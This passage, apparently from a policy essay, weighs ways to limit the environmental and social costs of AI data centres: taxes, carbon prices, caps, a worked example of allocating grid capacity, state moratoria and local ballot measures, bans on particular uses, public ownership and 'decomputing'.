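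A modest tax would raise money without stopping much construction. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a data centre about $88,000 a year for each megawatt it runs at full power. An AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to an estimate quoted in the dispute over xAI's turbines, so the tax would take less than 1 per cent of those earnings. Faivre and Cen accept that a tax may not reduce the number of data centres, but they expect it to encourage more efficient ones. The revenue could pay for grid repairs or lower household bills.

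Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio's regulator instead requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 60 therefore pays for 85, which discourages speculative requests.

Faivre and Cen acknowledge that companies may respond to the tax by moving their computing to places with lower taxes, and that operators may pass the cost on to small customers. Lobbying is also likely to weaken the tax, because a few rich companies would pay it while the benefits would be spread thinly over many people. Faivre and Cen warn that a company may treat a tax as permission to continue the harm, so they consider taxes a poor response to violations of rights such as privacy. The same reasoning applies to unpaid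 overtime and psychological injury among content moderators, where the remedy is to pay the workers and change the job.

Many economists would question whether a government should single out AI at all. A carbon price charges every polluter the same amount per tonne, so the cheapest cuts come first, whether in computing or in cement, and no official has to decide which computations are worthwhile. A price of $100 a tonne would cost a data centre about $350,000 a year per megawatt, or roughly 3 per cent of its revenue, if its electricity emitted an average of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. AI companies would probably keep building but would have a stronger reason to buy clean power.

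A carbon price is a better policy for carbon emissions than a special tax on AI. Where the law already caps power stations' emissions, as in the EU, a separate limit on data centres might mainly leave more permits for other polluters. But a carbon price does not address a town's water supply, noise or the pay of data workers, and the United States has no national carbon price. The objection therefore applies only to limits on AI whose sole purpose is to cut carbon, and only in places that price carbon properly.

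### Caps on energy and water

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) favour caps on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets" that limit computation itself. A cap fixes the total and lets the price adjust, unlike a tax, which fixes only the price. They write from a post-growth position, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for human well-being within environmental limits.

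The best argument for such limits concerns the rebound effect. If a region allows its data centres 100 megawatts and new chips need half as much electricity for the same work, operators can do twice as much computing within the same limit. The efficiency gain then benefits users without adding to the load on the grid.

O'Neill and colleagues say that caps "guarantee sustainability", but they offer no figure for them. The claim is true only if somebody sets the caps at the right level and they apply everywhere companies could move. Planetary boundaries describe the whole Earth, so turning one into a limit in litres for a particular town requires a political decision about how to share it.

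Forecasts are a risky basis for setting caps on data centres. *Within Bounds* (2025), a Green Screen Coalition statement signed by more than 90 organisations, calls for caps or moratoria on data centres' energy demand. It cites an International Energy Agency forecast that their electricity use could pass 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026. The agency's estimate for 2025 was 485 terawatt-hours, though the older forecast also included cryptocurrencies. A cap set at the forecast level would not have limited demand. The physical capacity of a local grid or aquifer is a sounder starting point.

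### An illustration: 900 megawatts of applications for 500

When a cap applies or a grid is full, somebody has to choose between applicants. In this invented example, a region's grid has 500 megawatts (MW) to spare at the busiest hours of the year, and four applicants want a total of 900 MW. They applied in the order shown, and each can accept part of its request. Bids are per megawatt per year.

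| Applicant | Wants | Bid per MW | First come | By price | By public test of need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks replacing coal furnaces with electric ones | 200 MW | $100,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| AI campus | 400 MW | $600,000 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Data centre for banks and public services | 150 MW | $300,000 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| Electric heating for homes and a hospital | 150 MW | $50,000 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
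| Total | 900 MW | | 500 | 500 | 500 |

First come, first served is simple and hard to corrupt. It also rewards whoever applies earliest, so developers have a reason to apply for sites they may never build.

The auction raises $270 million a year if each winner pays its bid, and the grid company could spend that on new lines for the losing bidders. But the hospital comes last because its budget is small. O'Neill and colleagues object to markets because markets allocate resources by people's ability to pay.

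The public test follows *Within Bounds*, which gives priority to schools, hospitals, households and the electrification of heat and transport. The steelworks comes next because it would stop burning coal. The banks' data centre gets the remaining capacity, and the AI campus gets none. If the campus would have spent half its time on medical research, the officials have made a serious mistake that they may not discover. They may also connect a steelworks that closes three years later. Applicants would learn to describe every project as essential, and a minister might favour a friend. Publishing the criteria, allowing appeals and withdrawing unused capacity would reduce these risks but not remove them.

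A mixture works better than any of the three alone. The region could reserve 150 MW for the homes and hospital and auction the other 350 MW. The AI campus would win all 350 MW and pay $210 million, so protecting the homes and hospital would reduce revenue by $60 million a year. Officials would have to define essential services but not judge companies against each other.

Without a carbon price, the steelworks would still burn coal. If switching to electricity cut its emissions by 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a price of $100 a tonne would make the switch worth an extra $150 million a year, or $750,000 per megawatt. The steelworks would then outbid the AI campus for the 200 MW it needs to switch, leaving the campus with 150 MW.

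A data centre campus might get more electricity if it could delay some of its computing. *Within Bounds* recommends running heavy computation when demand is low and renewable power is plentiful. The grid is full only at the busiest hours, so the grid operator might connect a campus that agreed to switch off during them. This arrangement suits training AI models better than running a service that has to answer customers immediately.

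### Moratoria and ballot measures

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused large new data centres in New York for up to a year. *New York freezes new data centres for a year* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the threshold at 50 megawatts and calls the order the first statewide freeze in the country. The state will use the time to write rules that protect the environment and the state's grid, according to *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (Associated Press, 2026).

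New York's moratorium could cause large losses. Bisnow's headline, *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), values the halted development at $10 billion. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that data centres and other large users were seeking grid connections for more than 12 gigawatts. Under the wider policy package, developers would also have to contribute to grid upgrades, and their tax incentives would be reconsidered. The pause is not over, so nobody can say yet whether it will produce better rules or only a year's delay.

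Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Its legislature voted to pause data centres of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The institute counts 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June. After the veto, MultiState, which tracks state legislation, predicted that campaigners would use ballot measures more over the summer.

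In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future data centres by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Business groups challenged the result in court. The city already had a large data centre under way, and limits on future projects can favour incumbents because a company that has finished building faces fewer new competitors for local land and power.

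In June, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved a citywide ban on data centers that only another vote can reverse. The official count showed 88 per cent support, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The developer of the project that started the dispute had already withdrawn it after the city council adopted a moratorium, according to *LA-area city sees first voter-approved measure to ban data centers* (2026). This suggests that even a temporary pause can end a project, although the public anger behind the moratorium may have been enough on its own.

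*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, among other measures, and rejected 13 proposals that favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. The results are weak evidence of national opinion because data centres mostly reach the ballot where they are already controversial.

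The way a threshold is written affects how easily a developer can avoid it. Under a limit of 50 megawatts, a company might propose two 45-megawatt sites. Grove City, Ohio, made avoidance harder by requiring a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) of water a day. A site that saved electricity by using more water would still need voters' approval if it exceeded the water limit.

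The usual objection to such limits is that data centres will go elsewhere. CoStar, a property information company, reports that some builders changed their investment plans after the vote in Monterey Park. When Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, developers built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia, although cheaper land and power also attracted them. Singapore then applied a public test of need by holding a competition for new projects. In 2023 it chose four, including one from Microsoft, with a total capacity of about 80 megawatts, partly for their efficiency and economic value.

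Whether relocation defeats the purpose of a local limit on data centres depends on the harm. Moving a data centre from a town with a falling water table to one with plenty of water solves the water problem, but moving it from a clean grid to a coal-heavy one raises emissions. A local vote is therefore a reasonable way to protect a local water supply but a poor way to protect the climate. Residents also have little reason to consider the benefits to users far away, just as a developer has little reason to consider the noise.

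### Bans on particular uses

*Within Bounds* proposes that technology companies disclose and end contracts that supply AI to the oil and gas industry, especially for exploration and drilling. Banning a particular use of AI can prevent harm that a cap on electricity use would miss, because a small amount of computing may help release a lot of carbon.

Schön and colleagues interviewed two academics about AI in the oil industry, a petroleum engineer and a specialist in climate technology policy. The engineer described how India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to choose three drilling sites, all of which proved productive. Nobody can say how much AI contributed without knowing how many wells the company's geologists would have found anyway. Both interviewees thought that AI mainly helps the industry increase production, and the policy specialist worried that it keeps oil companies competitive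 for longer.

They also agreed that AI can detect leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. A ban on using AI for oil exploration would preserve this benefit, unlike a ban on all AI sales to oil companies, but it is harder to enforce because the same cloud contract may cover both exploration and leak detection. According to the policy specialist, outsiders can see little beyond promotional videos and the occasional interview. Compulsory disclosure of contracts would therefore have to come first.

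Substitution is a serious weakness of limits on AI services for oil companies. If Microsoft stopped serving an oil company, the company could hire another supplier or adapt a model that anyone can download. A carbon price would discourage people from burning oil regardless of how it was found. The policy specialist also wants strict general climate policy but doubts that it will be enough. Where a country's carbon price is low or absent, a ban on AI for exploration might slow some projects, though refusing to license new fields would do so more directly.

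Bans on particular uses of AI are more practical when the person harmed is easy to identify. The EU's AI Act already forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A worker knows who the employer is and can complain to a regulator, and the employer can't avoid the rule by moving the workplace abroad.

### Business models that need constant growth in use

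Some critics think a list of forbidden uses doesn't address the cause, which is that AI companies have to keep increasing use to justify their spending. Schön and colleagues describe this process in advertising. A company uses AI to persuade people to buy more, and the extra profit pays for AI that persuades them better.

Proposals to break this cycle usually don't specify the rule precisely. A consumer regulator could require chatbots to stop suggesting follow-up questions unless the user asks for them, or make short answers and low-resolution images the default, in line with the UN University's suggestions. Such rules are easy to check, because an inspector only has to open the product. They may reduce total electricity use only slightly, since ordinary chat accounts for little of AI's consumption.

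Pricing matters more for video and agents. Under a flat monthly fee, the customer pays nothing extra for a tenth video, even though it takes as much electricity as the first. A charge for each use would discourage waste, but it would fall hardest on people and organizations with little money, including students and small charities.

Faivre and Cen discuss taxes on unusually high profits, which would take some of the gains from dominating a market. They point out that such a tax applies equally to good and bad uses of AI. It would also do little to restrain a company growing fast at a loss.

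Growth in use is an imperfect target for regulation. A service that helps factories save energy does more good as it spreads, and one with a stable number of users can still drain an aquifer. Regulators who can measure the harm should limit the harm itself and treat growth as a warning sign.

### Common ownership

As well as changing the rules, O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main AI laboratories into non-profit organisations under collective ownership, or moving development to an international body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The public would help decide the purposes of AI, for example through citizens' assemblies. The researchers argue that a laboratory could aim for "enough" if it had no shareholders expecting growth.

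Non-profit or public ownership may not limit the harm AI does. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but created a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more money for computing. A public owner may want growth, revenue or national prestige as much as a private one does. India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation, which is mostly state-owned, used AI to find new wells. O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that co-operatives and non-profits respond better to environmental problems, but few such organisations have needed nearly as much capital as a leading AI developer.

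Villela's *Beyond Ethical AI* studies how community-owned AI might survive. A co-operative would probably still rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and run on Nvidia's chips, and its funders might press it to grow. Villela concludes that "ownership alone may be insufficient", though this early-stage research has so far produced more questions than findings. A co-operative of data workers would face a similar limit, because its members could share the income fairly but a few large developers would still set the price of the work.

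### Decomputing

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, uses "decomputing" to mean a deliberate retreat from very large-scale computing and from the habit of handing social problems to machines. Advocates of frugal AI look for the lightest tool for a given task, whereas McQuillan also questions the task itself. If a benefits office wanted software to rank claims because it had too few staff, an advocate of frugal AI might recommend a smaller model, while a supporter of decomputing would ask why the office is short of staff and why the rules are so complicated.

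McQuillan draws on the degrowth movement and the philosopher Ivan Illich, who preferred tools that people can understand and control. Workers and communities would decide through their own assemblies and enforce their decisions by refusing to build, use or host a system. Cowlishaw, Fritsch and Thorne take a related position in *Adoption, Hype, Refusal, and Resistance*. They distinguish individual refusal, such as a writer's promise not to use AI, from collective resistance, which they support. They treat frugal AI as a partial refusal that leaves room for the larger question.

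One of their examples of resistance is the 2023 American screenwriters' strike. The contract that ended it prevents studios from forcing writers to use AI but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. These terms are much more limited than decomputing, but they are binding, and writers can enforce them through their union. Workers who are easier to replace, such as data labellers, would have more trouble winning the same terms.

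Decomputing would eliminate useful applications, though some would survive. O'Neill and colleagues praise AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took little computing to train by today's standards. But large general-purpose models now do a growing share of scientific work, and many disabled people rely on them to describe images or turn speech into text. A retreat from large-scale computing would deprive these users of more each year, and a fair assembly would have to include them.

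Assemblies might also choose more AI. A poor town may want the tax revenue from a data centre, and hospital staff may welcome software that writes their notes. Supporters of decomputing could try to persuade them otherwise, but some communities will accept these systems if the decision is theirs.
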